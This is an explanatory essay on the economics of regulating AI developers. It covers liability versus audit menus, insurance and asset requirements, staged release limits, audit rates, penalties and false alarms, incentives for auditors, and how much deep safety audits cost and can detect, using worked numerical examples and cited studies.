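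In the example, the risky firm takes the audit only if it expects to pay at least 45% of the harm, or $4.5 billion, because 2% of that is $90 million, the cost of the audit option. It might expect to pay less if its assets are limited. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes other reasons in the market for AI legal advice, where many providers are young companies with little money. Providers often limit their liability in their terms of service. Victims also have to prove that the system caused their loss, and many of them turned to AI because they could not afford a lawyer. A rich firm that expects most victims to fail in court will therefore make much the same choice as a firm with few assets.

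Capping liability can even reverse the sorting. With a $1 billion cap, liability costs the risky firm only 19 more than the safe one, while the audit option still costs it 60 more. If the regulator adds a reward of 30 to the audit option, the safe firm chooses it at a net cost of 0, instead of 1 under liability. Provided that auditors would enforce the repairs, the audit would cost the risky firm a net 60, so it stays under liability at 20. The firms have sorted themselves, as the article later describes, but the risky one is now under liability, where nobody inspects it and it pays for a tenth of the harm it can expect to cause. A reward above 70 would bring it into the audit, along with every safe firm.

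Whether AI developers are judgment-proof depends on the developer and the size of the harm. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether they could pay about $20 billion, which Trout takes to be the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, with net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars each. Start-ups are less able to pay because much of their value lies in algorithms, from which creditors may recover little, and in staff, who can leave.

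Two of Trout's examples, Mistral and Cohere, had annual revenues of about $30 million and $100 million in mid-2025. A catastrophe costing several trillion dollars would exceed the net assets of even the richest developers.

Fryer's menu would therefore sort firms partly by wealth. A risky firm with large assets would choose the audit, while an equally risky firm with small assets would choose liability, as safe firms do. The regulator cannot treat the choice of liability as evidence of safety unless it also knows how much the firm could pay.

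### Making firms face the cost of harm

Compulsory insurance is the best-known remedy. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, the person's expected liability is $1,000. If the law requires cover of $500,000, the premium alone is $5,000, so the person pays in advance for harm that exceeds their assets.

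If Fryer's liability option required insurance for the full $10 billion, and insurers could tell the firms apart, fair premiums would be $10 million and $200 million. The safe firm would again choose liability and the risky one the audit. (Firms would also need enough money to pay the premium.)

Insurers that can't tell safe firms from risky ones have to charge both the same premium. If half the firms are risky, that premium is 105, and the safe firms prefer the audit, which costs 30. Only risky firms would then want insurance, which raises the premium to 200, so they prefer the audit too. Every firm is audited, and the regulator doesn't save on auditors as it had hoped. If fewer than about one firm in ten is risky, the shared premium is below 30 and every firm chooses liability, so safe and risky firms again make the same choice.

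Insurance can also weaken the motive for care, because a fully insured firm whose premium does not depend on its behaviour saves nothing by making repairs. Shavell shows that when insurers cannot observe care, compulsory insurance can be worse than requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets. To set accurate premiums, an insurer of AI firms would need much of the access that a deep audit requires. A firm that chose liability would then have to open its records, though perhaps only to its insurer.

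Trout is more optimistic about insurers. He cites studies of environmental hazards, including Boomhower's 2019 work on drilling, as evidence that judgment-proof firms take too little care and that compulsory insurance can help. For AI, Trout recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the developers, would cover the few largest companies. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would still bear the risk itself.

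Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. The paper nevertheless concludes that insurance would do little about judgment-proofness at the largest developers. Its case for insuring them depends more on other problems, such as the race for market share and underinvestment in safety research that competitors could also use.

A minimum asset requirement is simpler, but Shavell (1986) notes that it can also exclude firms that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant might be capable of causing millions of dollars in losses but have expected losses of only $100,000, which its owner might be willing to pay for without having millions in assets. A menu reduces this problem because the regulator can apply the requirement to the liability option alone. Under the example menu, firms with less than $4.5 billion in assets would have to take the audit but could stay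 in business. The regulator would learn nothing from their choice, but a risky firm could not avoid inspection by choosing liability it couldn't pay. Safe start-ups would pay 30 for an audit they don't need, so the regulator might want to subsidise it.

Companies can get around asset requirements and liability by moving risky work into a subsidiary with little money or otherwise shielding their assets. Courts or legislators can respond by making parent companies liable too. Shavell argues that this reduces risk to the extent that the parent has assets and can control what the subsidiary does. Shavell also considers criminal penalties and direct safety rules, but the rules bring back the original difficulty because they work only if the regulator can devise suitable ones and check that firms follow them.

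Safe harbours have the same weakness as the liability option. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, would protect developers under private oversight from lawsuits over misuse by users. A firm has little reason to value this protection if it doesn't expect to pay much in such lawsuits.

Liability can make firms too cautious even when they can pay it. Fryer reports working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because of the legal exposure, although the algorithms chose more on merit than human judgment alone. This is anecdotal, and the exposure came from broad hiring rules, not from strict liability for catastrophes. But a safe firm facing uncertain liability might likewise withdraw a useful product.

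### Firms that do not know their own risk

The analysis so far assumes that each firm knows whether it is safe or risky. Fryer recognises that some firms do not, such as start-ups still learning about their own systems, and proposes a provisional track for them.

A firm that is unsure whether it is safe or risky will choose according to its beliefs. In the original example, with full liability, suppose it thinks the two are equally likely. Liability would cost it 105 on average, and the audit option 30 + 30 = 60, so it takes the audit. This is a good result, because the firm will learn from the audit whether it is safe or risky. Any firm that sees more than about a 15% chance of being risky also takes the audit.

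But a risky firm that puts this chance at 5% expects liability to cost it 19.5 and the audit 33, so it chooses liability. Trout thinks overconfidence is common in the AI industry because the industry is young and has many optimistic founders. If so, the liability track will contain overconfident firms as well as safe ones, no matter how much money the firms have.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) analyses this kind of disagreement. In its model, a developer can release an AI system to part or all of the population, learn from the results, and then expand or withdraw it. At first, nobody knows how much harm the system will do to people who don't use it. The developer is sincerely more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator cannot see how optimistic the developer is.

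A tax on the harm that actually occurs works much like strict liability. If the developer and the regulator had the same beliefs, the tax would make the developer act as the regulator wants. But an optimistic developer expects a smaller tax bill than the regulator does, so it releases systems that the regulator would hold back. A developer that is certain its system is harmless ignores the tax.

The regulator could instead tax expected harm in advance, using its own estimate. The right tax would still depend on the developer's beliefs. A pessimistic developer needs a lower tax because it may suffer some of the harm itself and so already holds back. An optimistic developer expects good news from early use and wants to expose too many people to get it. If the regulator asks developers what they believe, they gain by feigning pessimism, because pessimists pay less.

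Invented values in the model's formula illustrate the disagreement about early use. Suppose a trial's chance of revealing the harm equals the square root of the share of the population it includes, so a trial on everyone would certainly reveal it. The best share to include is then (r/2)², where r is the expected benefit of the information, per member of the population, divided by the net cost of exposing one more person. A regulator that puts r at 0.2 wants a trial on 1% of the population, which has a 10% chance of revealing the harm. A developer that puts r at 0.6 wants a trial on 9%.

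Guerreiro and colleagues' solution is for the regulator to set the number of users directly. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if it expects little harm and otherwise limits the trial, here to 1% of the population. In the second stage, it uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants a trial larger than the limit, so they all run trials of exactly that size, and the regulator does not need to know what they believe. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing as a voluntary example, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations before any wider deployment.

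The result holds only against taxes at a fixed rate per user. An appendix shows that the regulator could do just as well with a tax that takes away the gains of any developer that departs from the desired number of users, though such a tax is effectively a limit on the number of users. The two-stage policy also works when developers cannot pay for large harms, whereas a tax on actual harm then fails even if everyone agrees about the risk.

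The ranking of testing and liability may depend on the model's setup. An earlier version of *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* found that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing was enough, but that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome.

The policy also takes the regulator's beliefs as the standard, so it is only as good as those beliefs. In the model, harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which fits misinformation or fraud better than dangers that one malicious user could cause or that arise inside the company before release. If a release is irreversible, a trial has no value in the model, and the regulator can only allow or forbid the system. Guerreiro and colleagues add that liability works well when developers broadly agree with regulators and know much more about the risks.

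Testing under their policy produces information that neither side had, whereas a menu reveals what a developer already knows, so the policy is not a menu. But it could specify what happens on Fryer's provisional track. A firm unsure of its risk would release its system to a limited number of users, and the regulator would offer it the choice between audit and liability after the results came in. An overconfident firm might by then have learned enough to choose the audit. A firm that already knew it was risky could pretend to be unsure to delay the cost of 90, but it would give up the income from a full release in the meantime.

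## Setting how often to audit and how much to penalise

In the two-track example, developers sort themselves only if a developer that skimps on the open track can expect to lose at least $30 million a year. The regulator can reach that figure with frequent audits and modest penalties, or with rare audits and severe ones. Both approaches depend on auditors being able to recognise skimping.

### The lowest audit rate that works

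The detection rate is the chance that a deep audit faults a developer that skimped. Since the expected penalty (audit rate × detection rate × loss if caught) must be at least as large as the gap,

lowest audit rate = gap ÷ (detection rate × loss if caught).

Suppose auditors catch 80% of the skimping developers they audit, and each developer they catch loses the reward of 30 and pays a fine of 120, for a total loss of 150. With a gap of 30, the regulator has to audit 30 / (0.8 × 150) = 25% of the developers on the open track each year. If a deep audit costs $5 million, auditing costs an average of $1.25 million a year per developer on that track, far less than the reward is worth.

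Requiring high effort from every developer would take an expected penalty of 60, and therefore an audit rate of 50%. If there are ten developers and half are diligent, this requirement would take five audits a year. The menu would take an average of 1.25 audits a year, but it secures high effort from only five developers.

| Loss if caught | Lowest audit rate | Audit cost per developer |
|---|---|---|
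| 300 | 12.5% | 0.6 |
| 150 | 25% | 1.25 |
| 75 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 37.5 | 100% | 5 |

If a developer caught skimping loses less than 37.5, no audit rate is high enough to support a gap of 30. If the law caps the loss at $1 million, the expected penalty is at most 0.8 even when the regulator audits every developer every year, so a high-cost developer gains at least 29.2 by joining and skimping. Taking back the reward as well raises the loss to 31 and the expected penalty to 24.8, which is still too low. A smaller reward also fails, because the diligent developer needs a gap of 20. With a detection rate of 0.8, audits can support a gap of at most 4, even if the regulator takes back the reward and adds a $1 million fine. Auditors would have to catch more than 95% of skimping developers to support a gap of 20.

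In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) derive a rule of the same form for people who might misreport their circumstances to get a benefit. One example is an American welfare programme limited to applicants with less than $2,000 in countable assets. The audit rate that removes the temptation to lie is the gain from a false claim divided by the penalty for it. They also mention penalties that grow with the gain, such as Chinese fines of five to ten times the turnover from an unlicensed export. Such penalties would suit an AI regulator that is unsure what its reward is worth. If the loss is always five times the reward and the detection rate is 0.8, the lowest sufficient audit rate is 25%, whatever the reward is worth.

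Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never leave the auditing body worse off. They also find conditions under which it gains nothing by waiting to see how many people make each claim before setting audit rates. The second result assumes there are so many claimants that no single one affects the totals, which is not true of a handful of AI developers. Also, in their model, an audit never faults an honest claimant.

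### When auditors fault a careful developer

Real auditors will sometimes conclude that a careful developer has skimped. Suppose they do so in 10% of audits of careful developers (the false-alarm rate). A developer that complies on the open track then has a 25% × 10% = 2.5% chance each year of losing 150, so it expects to lose 3.75. Its gain from joining falls from 10 to 6.25.

It might seem kinder to careful developers to audit less often. But if the regulator halves the audit rate to 12.5%, it has to double the loss to 300 to keep skimping unattractive, and the expected loss of a compliant developer is still 3.75. At the lowest audit rate that works, this loss is always

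gap × (false-alarm rate ÷ detection rate),

which contains neither the penalty nor the audit rate. The regulator can reduce it only with a smaller gap or with auditors who are better at telling careful developers from skimping ones.

False alarms also raise the smallest gap that will attract the diligent developer, from 20 to about 22.9 with one false alarm for every eight detections, as here. It rises to 30 with one for every three and to 40 with one for every two, and a gap of 40 requires an expected penalty of 40. If auditors fault diligent developers as often as skimping ones, no gap works.

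The regulator can improve the ratio by penalising a developer only if a second, independent team also faults it. If the two teams' errors are unrelated, the false-alarm rate falls from 10% to 1% and the detection rate from 80% to 64%. The regulator must then audit 31% of developers instead of 25%, and sometimes pay for a second audit, which raises its cost per compliant developer from $1.25 million to about $1.7 million. A compliant developer's expected loss from false alarms falls from $3.75 million to about $0.5 million. In practice the saving would be smaller, because two teams that read the same confusing records may well make the same mistake.

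Two penalties with the same expected value can also affect a company differently. A small developer may tolerate a 2.5% chance of losing 150 but not a 1.25% chance of losing 300, if losing 300 would bankrupt it. Severe penalties can therefore keep small, careful developers off the open track. Raising the penalty to 300 also adds little deterrence for a company that could not pay that much. A regulator with enough auditors therefore has reason to prefer more audits and a smaller penalty.

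### Why audits can be random

Economists first studied these problems in lending. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979), Robert Townsend considered an investor who cannot see what a borrower's project has earned without paying to check. If the investor must either always or never check a given report of earnings, the best contract looks like ordinary debt. The borrower makes a fixed repayment, and the investor checks only if the borrower claims to be unable to make it. Townsend also showed that checking at random can be better.

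Suppose a borrower owes 60 and the project has earned either 100 or 40. A borrower with 100 who claims to have 40 hands over 40 and saves 20. If the investor takes everything from a borrower it catches lying, the liar loses the 60 it would have kept. The investor therefore needs to check only a third (20 / 60) of claims of low earnings. This is the audit-rate formula with a detection rate of 1.

Baron and Besanko apply the same idea to regulation, with a policy of auditing monopolies that report high costs. In *Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (1989), Mookherjee and Png studied people who dislike risk. They found that audits should be random, and that people whose audits show they told the truth should be rewarded.

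Rewarding developers for passing an audit would help an AI regulator that cannot impose large fines. Suppose it pays nothing in advance and 120 to each developer that passes. At an audit rate of 25%, and ignoring false alarms, a compliant developer still expects to receive 30. A skimping developer that is audited has a 20% chance of passing and receiving 120, and an 80% chance of being fined. A fine of 30 cancels its expected gain, whereas the original design needed a fine of 120 as well as the loss of the reward. However, a compliant developer receives its reward in only one year out of four on average, which a young company may find hard to plan around.

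The regulator could go further and audit 2.5% of developers, paying each 1,200, or audit 0.25% and pay each 12,000. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, shows that in a model where a buyer can promise any payment after an inspection, the buyer can always save money by promising more and inspecting less, so there is no best contract. A best contract does exist if the payment after an inspection cannot exceed the payment without one, or if the buyer cannot commit to an inspection rate in advance. In practice, an AI regulator is limited by its budget and the developers' patience.

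### Paying more or inspecting more

*Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (Fallah and Jordan, 2023) models payments and random inspections together. A principal, such as a government buying a service, pays each company a share of the value it produces. The company chooses how hard to work on the service and whether to take a costly safety step. Skipping that step may cause a disaster, in which case the company receives nothing. The principal can also inspect at random before the results are known. An inspection shows only whether the company took the safety step, and a company that fails it also receives nothing.

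Without inspections, payment alone may not be enough to make a company take a safety step. Suppose the service is worth 100 at most, the step costs 5, and skipping it causes a disaster 1% of the time. Even a company that receives the full 100 unless there is a disaster saves 5 by skipping the step and loses only 1 on average. Fallah and Jordan prove that when payment is a share of the value produced, no share makes the company take the step if the chance of disaster is below the step's cost divided by the highest possible value, which is 5% here. This is a serious limit for AI, where the harms of most concern are rare.

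Inspections can fill the gap. If the company in this example receives 50, an inspection rate of about 9% is enough for it to take the safety step. If it receives 25, the rate must be about 19%, because the company has less to lose. Fallah and Jordan show that when inspections become more expensive, the principal should pay more and inspect less. When the safety step becomes more expensive, the principal should pay at least as much as before, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall. The company is more tempted to skip the step, which calls for more inspections, but higher pay also gives it more to lose, which reduces the need for them.

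A regulator that wants developers to sort themselves must audit more often when it raises the reward. The opposite holds in Fallah and Jordan's model, where every company takes the contract and higher pay only makes it more careful to keep it. On the open track, a higher reward also attracts high-cost developers that would otherwise have stayed away. If the fine stays at 120 and a developer that is caught also loses its reward, the required audit rate is 18% for a reward of 20, 25% for a reward of 30, and 37% for a reward of 50. If the regulator instead wants high-cost developers to join and comply, a higher reward reduces the required audit rate, as in Fallah and Jordan's model, from 42% at a reward of 60 to 34% at a reward of 100.

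Their model also covers a principal with several companies and a limited number of inspectors. Inspecting similar companies equally is not always best. In one numerical example, the principal gains more by giving all its spare inspections to one of two identical companies than by splitting them evenly.

In another case, the companies differ only in how much they cost to inspect, and half are expensive. Once there are enough companies, the principal spends its whole inspection budget on the cheaper half. It pays the others more to keep them safe, so a company gains by being expensive to inspect.

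This result assumes that high enough pay can get developers to take the safety step without any inspections, which is unlikely for rare disasters. But if a regulator with a fixed budget avoided expensive audits, AI developers would still benefit from making their audits expensive by keeping poor records, restricting access or spreading their work over many systems. The regulator could respond by charging developers for any audit costs above a normal level, or by treating missing records as a failed audit. The second response would produce more false alarms, since a young company can keep poor records even when it is careful about safety.

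### Keeping the promise to audit

All of these audit rates depend on the regulator carrying out the audits it has announced. Once developers have sorted themselves, everyone on the open track is complying, so each audit there costs $5 million and finds only false alarms. A regulator short of money will be tempted to announce audits and then skip them, and developers who expect this will skimp on safety.

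If the regulator instead audits only when an audit is worth its cost, some skimping will continue. Suppose catching one skimping developer is worth 50 to the regulator. An audit costs 5 and catches a skimping developer 80% of the time, so it is worth its cost only if at least 5 / (0.8 × 50) = 12.5% of the developers on the open track are skimping. This share depends on the regulator's own costs and benefits, so higher penalties do not change it unless the regulator values the fines themselves.

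The regulator can make its promise more believable by giving up some discretion. For example, a law could fix the audit rate, and a separate body with its own budget could choose developers by public lottery and audit them.

The temptation is also weaker if audits improve safety at the companies that receive them. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 California workplaces that inspectors had chosen at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers detected no harm to employment, wages, sales or credit ratings.

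Both groups could expect some chance of an inspection, so the comparison measures the effect of an actual visit. It does not test whether the threat of a visit deters anyone, and the audit-rate formula depends on that deterrence. A workplace inspector can also point to an unguarded machine and have it fixed, while an AI auditor may find it harder to identify a specific repair. Still, the result gives a regulator a reason to audit companies it does not suspect.

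Regulators can also send inspectors where the danger seems greatest. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a US federal programme that selects workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average. An AI regulator has no comparable record of frequent small accidents, which makes random selection more attractive.

### Paying auditors to find skimping

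The detection rate depends on auditors' skill and on how much they want to find skimping. The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026) points out that AI companies pay the evaluators who grade them. This arrangement is spreading, as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

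An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much the arrangement can matter. Since 1996, the state had required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year to measure their pollution. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were evidently skipping measurements.

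In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to change the audit rules for a randomly chosen group of about half of 473 factories. They randomly assigned each of these factories an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

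Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. The new rules reduced such false reports by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the improvement was not due only to better auditors taking part. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest drops at the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

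These figures allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. Under the old rules, about 44% of repeat readings were above the legal limit but only about 16% of audit readings were, so auditors reported at most 35% of the violations. Under the new rules, the shares were about 39% and 33%, which gives a detection rate of at most 86%. With a gap of 30 and a loss of 150, a regulator would have to audit 57% of developers at the old detection rate and 23% at the new one. Changing how auditors are chosen and paid could therefore have as much effect as doubling the number of audits.

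Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support one another, since higher pay without repeat measurements, for example, would leave room for bribes. The regulator was also already willing to act on bad reports, and had cut off the water or electricity of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment. Measuring pollution again a week later is fairly cheap, whereas a second audit of safety effort might cost as much as the first, and two honest auditors could disagree about how much effort a developer had made.

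Repeat audits can also be used to set auditors' pay. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, model a market in which the government licenses private regulators and every AI company must use one. Each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection methods. In the main example, these methods cost the regulator 1 unit and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a regulator without them catches none. Companies can see whether their regulator has invested before they decide how safely to behave.

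Paying such a regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches does not keep companies safe. If good methods persuade companies to behave safely, the regulator catches nobody and loses the 1 it invested. It therefore stops investing, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova and colleagues propose "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the regulator a fixed sum for each company and takes it back if the regulator has missed unsafe behaviour. With a sum of 1.2, a regulator that invests and deters its companies earns 0.2 after the cost of investing. One that doesn't invest earns nothing, because its companies behave unsafely and it fails to detect this. In this example, the regulator does better by investing as long as the sum exceeds the cost of doing so.

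They then simulated 50 regulators and 50 companies that tend to copy whatever has worked best for others. Bounties barely changed the companies' behaviour. Under vigilant incentives, many regulators invested and companies became safer, but the improvement was incomplete. When companies were safe whatever their regulator did, a regulator could stop investing and still collect its pay, which allowed unsafe behaviour to return. Much larger payments would have kept more regulators investing, but they would also have slowed companies whose products posed little risk.

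Vigilant incentives require a government that can find out what its regulators have missed. In the model, it always does. If it discovered only one in five of these failures, which is the share of readings that Duflo and colleagues repeated, the payment would have to exceed 5 instead of 1. The scheme also gives auditors no reason to avoid false alarms, since an auditor that faults every developer never misses a guilty one. Paying auditors based on whether a repeat audit agrees with them could discourage both misses and false alarms.

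### What deep AI audits cost and can detect

The $5 million figure per audit is invented, but it is not far from existing estimates. Brundage and colleagues estimated the cost of each of their four levels of assurance, though they describe these estimates as very uncertain. They also listed what auditors could find at each level.

| Level | Duration | Cost | What auditors can find | What they would miss |
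|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Negligence, selective reporting, broken policies in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, lasting concealment, secret training runs |
| 3 | Several years | Several million a year | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Very sophisticated deception |
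| 4 | Continuous | Several million a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

An audit at the first level reveals little about safety effort, because the auditors mostly accept what the company tells them. At the second level, they can see from the company's allocation records how much computing power went to safety work. Release checklists and decision records show whether the company delayed a model when its own policy required it, and staff interviews help show whether people followed the policy in practice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues expected second-level audits to become possible by the middle of the year, given enough investment.

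Auditors at the second level still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. They might therefore detect skimping 40% of the time when a developer is merely sloppy, but only 5% of the time when it hides the skimping. With a gap of 30, a loss of 150 and a 40% detection rate, the regulator would have to audit half of the developers on the open track. At $1 million an audit, this would cost $0.5 million per developer, less than the $1.25 million in the main example. But at a 5% detection rate, the expected penalty would be only 7.5, well below the gap of 30, even if the regulator audited everyone. Cheaper audits can therefore be good value for deterring carelessness but fail to deter deliberate deception, which is the greater concern on a track that rewards developers for looking diligent.

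Third-level audits could catch most deception, but Brundage and colleagues thought they might be feasible in early 2027 at the earliest. They also do not fit a system of random selection, because the auditors stay with a company for years and follow its decisions as it makes them, so the audit rate is in effect 100%. These audits would cost about $5 million per developer each year, but the loss for a developer that is caught could be as low as 37.5. If the regulator took back the reward of 30, it would need a fine of only 7.5. Continuous audits may therefore suit a regulator that has money but little power to punish.

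A developer can also direct its safety effort to where auditors are likely to look. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a well-controlled main product can miss a riskier model that the company uses internally or supplies to a few customers. Auditors would have to be free to choose which systems to examine, and the developer should not know their choice in advance. If auditors look only at current practice, a developer can skimp on safety until it receives notice of an audit, so auditors also need records from the rest of the year.

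Current rules require less access. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access to test them. Such tests reveal little about the effort behind a model's behaviour.

A shortage of auditors may constrain the regulator more than a shortage of money. With ten developers on the open track and an audit rate of 25%, the regulator would need 2.5 deep audits a year, costing $12.5 million in total. For comparison, The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI, the institute Brundage founded to promote independent audits, had raised $7.5 million by its launch and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff. Krywko also reports, in *Can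 independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods used to evaluate them. If this lowered the detection rate from 80% to 40%, the regulator would need twice as many audits to keep developers sorted.

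## Letting developers ask to be verified

A regulator that is short of auditors can let developers ask for an audit instead of deciding itself which ones to inspect. Developers with good safety practices have the most to gain by asking, so the regulator may also learn something about those that don't ask.

### Why silence can give a developer away

Suppose a government department is buying AI models from four developers. Some models are safer than others, so they are worth $100 million, $60 million, $40 million and $0 to the department. Each developer knows what its own model is worth, but the department does not. The department pays each verified developer its model's true value and each unverified developer the average value of the unverified models. Verification costs a developer $15 million.

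If nobody verifies, each developer receives 50. The best one therefore verifies and keeps 100 − 15 = 85. The other three are worth only 33 on average, so the second verifies too and keeps 45. That leaves two developers worth 20 on average, so the third verifies and keeps 25. The fourth gains nothing from an audit, but the department can infer from its silence that its model is worthless.

Economists call this unravelling. The classic accounts are Grossman's *The informational role of warranties and private disclosure about product quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good news and bad news* (1981).

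| Value of the model | Payment if this developer and all weaker ones stay silent | Kept after verifying at 15 | Kept after verifying at 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 85 | 75 |
| 60 | 33 | 45 | 35 |
| 40 | 20 | 25 | 15 |
| 0 | 0 | −15 | −25 |

If verification costs 25, the process stops earlier. The third developer would keep 15 by verifying but receives 20 by staying unverified like the fourth, so the department overpays for the fourth's worthless model. A subsidy that cut the cost below 20 would lead the third developer to verify.

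The result also depends on what the department believes. If it assumed from the start that every silent developer was worth nothing, the third developer would verify even at a cost of 25, because keeping 15 is better than receiving nothing. The department's assumption would then be correct. If it instead kept paying 50 for any silent developer, only the best developer would verify when verification costs 15, and the department would pay 150 for the other three models, which are worth 100 in total.

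Experiments suggest that people are too trusting when others stay silent. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) studied a simple game in which a sender can disclose private information to a receiver. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted this accurately, and how much they withheld depended on what they expected. A VoxEU column on voluntary disclosure concludes that policymakers should help customers interpret silence.

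An AI regulator could check its assumptions about silent developers by auditing a few of them at random. This would also guard against judging them too harshly, because a developer can have innocent reasons for silence. It may not know how safe its systems are, or it may fear that auditors will leak its trade secrets. A small company may also find the audit too expensive. In the example, a developer worth 40 that faces a cost of 45 will stay silent whatever the department believes.

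Verification doesn't by itself make any of the four models safer, and the three developers that get verified spend 15 each, or 45 in total. It is worthwhile if the department stops buying the worthless model or if developers respond by improving their models. A verified developer that raises its model's value from 40 to 60 earns another 20. If an unverified developer makes the same improvement, it shares the gain with every other unverified developer, because the improvement only raises the average value of their models.

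### Audits that a claim sets off

The regulator in the two-track example could use this approach by paying the reward of 30 only to developers that claim it and then pass a deep audit. With the error rates used earlier, auditors pass 90% of diligent developers and 20% of skimping ones. A skimping developer that claims the reward can therefore expect 20% × 30 = 6, so a fee of 6 per claim cancels its expected gain without any fine. A diligent developer can expect 90% × 30 = 27, which leaves it with 1 after spending 20 on effort and 6 on the fee.

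With random audits at a rate of 25%, a developer caught skimping had to lose 150. Claim-triggered audits therefore suit a regulator with little power to punish, but they need more auditors. If five diligent developers claim the reward, the regulator must do five deep audits a year instead of an average of 1.25.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies how to save on such checks when several applicants want a single prize. For AI, the prize might be a large public contract or a block of government computing power. Each applicant knows how much good would come of its winning. The body awarding the prize can check an applicant's claim at a cost, but it cannot charge applicants or pay them.

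In Ben-Porath and colleagues' solution, the regulator favours one applicant, who wins without a check if no other applicant claims a value above a certain threshold. Otherwise, the regulator checks the applicant whose claim is highest after subtracting the cost of checking, and awards them the prize if the claim is true.

Suppose there are two developers, each equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 to the regulator, and a check costs 8. The best threshold is then a claim of 40. If the regulator gives the prize to the favoured developer without a check, it gets 50 on average. If the other developer is worth exactly 40, asking both and checking the better one also gets it 50 on average. In 40% of cases the favoured developer is worth less than 40, so the regulator chooses the other and gets 40. In the remaining 60%, it chooses the favoured developer and gets 70 on average. The overall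 average is 58, or 50 after subtracting the cost of the check. A check is therefore worth its cost only when the other developer claims more than 40.

Neither developer gains by lying under this rule. If the unfavoured developer is worth less than 40, any exaggerated claim high enough to win triggers a check that exposes it. The favoured developer wins whatever it says if its rival is worth less than 40. If its rival is worth more than 40, the favoured developer must be checked before it can win. The rule gives the regulator about 60.8 on average, after paying for checks in 60% of cases. Always checking the higher claim would give it 58.7, and choosing blindly would give it 50.

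Ben-Porath and colleagues explain the rule by improving a simpler one in steps. They start with a regulator that always checks the applicant with the highest claim. This is wasteful when that claim is below the cost of a check, so the regulator can then award the prize unchecked. If it always gives these unchecked prizes to the same applicant, that applicant has no reason to lie when the others all make low claims. The regulator can therefore also skip the check when only the favoured applicant makes a high claim.

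Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no more complicated scheme does better, which these steps alone do not show. Every optimal rule either favours one applicant in this way or chooses at random between equally good rules that do. *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Erlanson and Kleiner, 2019) later gave a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best.

All else being equal, the regulator should favour the applicant that is most expensive to check. If a check costs 18 for one developer and 8 for another, the regulator should favour the first. Developers would then profit from being hard to inspect, as in Fallah and Jordan's model. The regulator should also favour applicants with better prospects and those it is more certain about, which would tend to help established companies. A public body might find this favouritism hard to defend, although it could draw lots between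 applicants that look alike.

The rule assumes that checks are perfectly accurate and that an applicant caught lying loses the whole prize. *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties* (Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk, 2017) studies the case where the winner is checked only after receiving the prize and the penalty for a false claim is limited. With many applicants, the best scheme shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then draws a winner at random.

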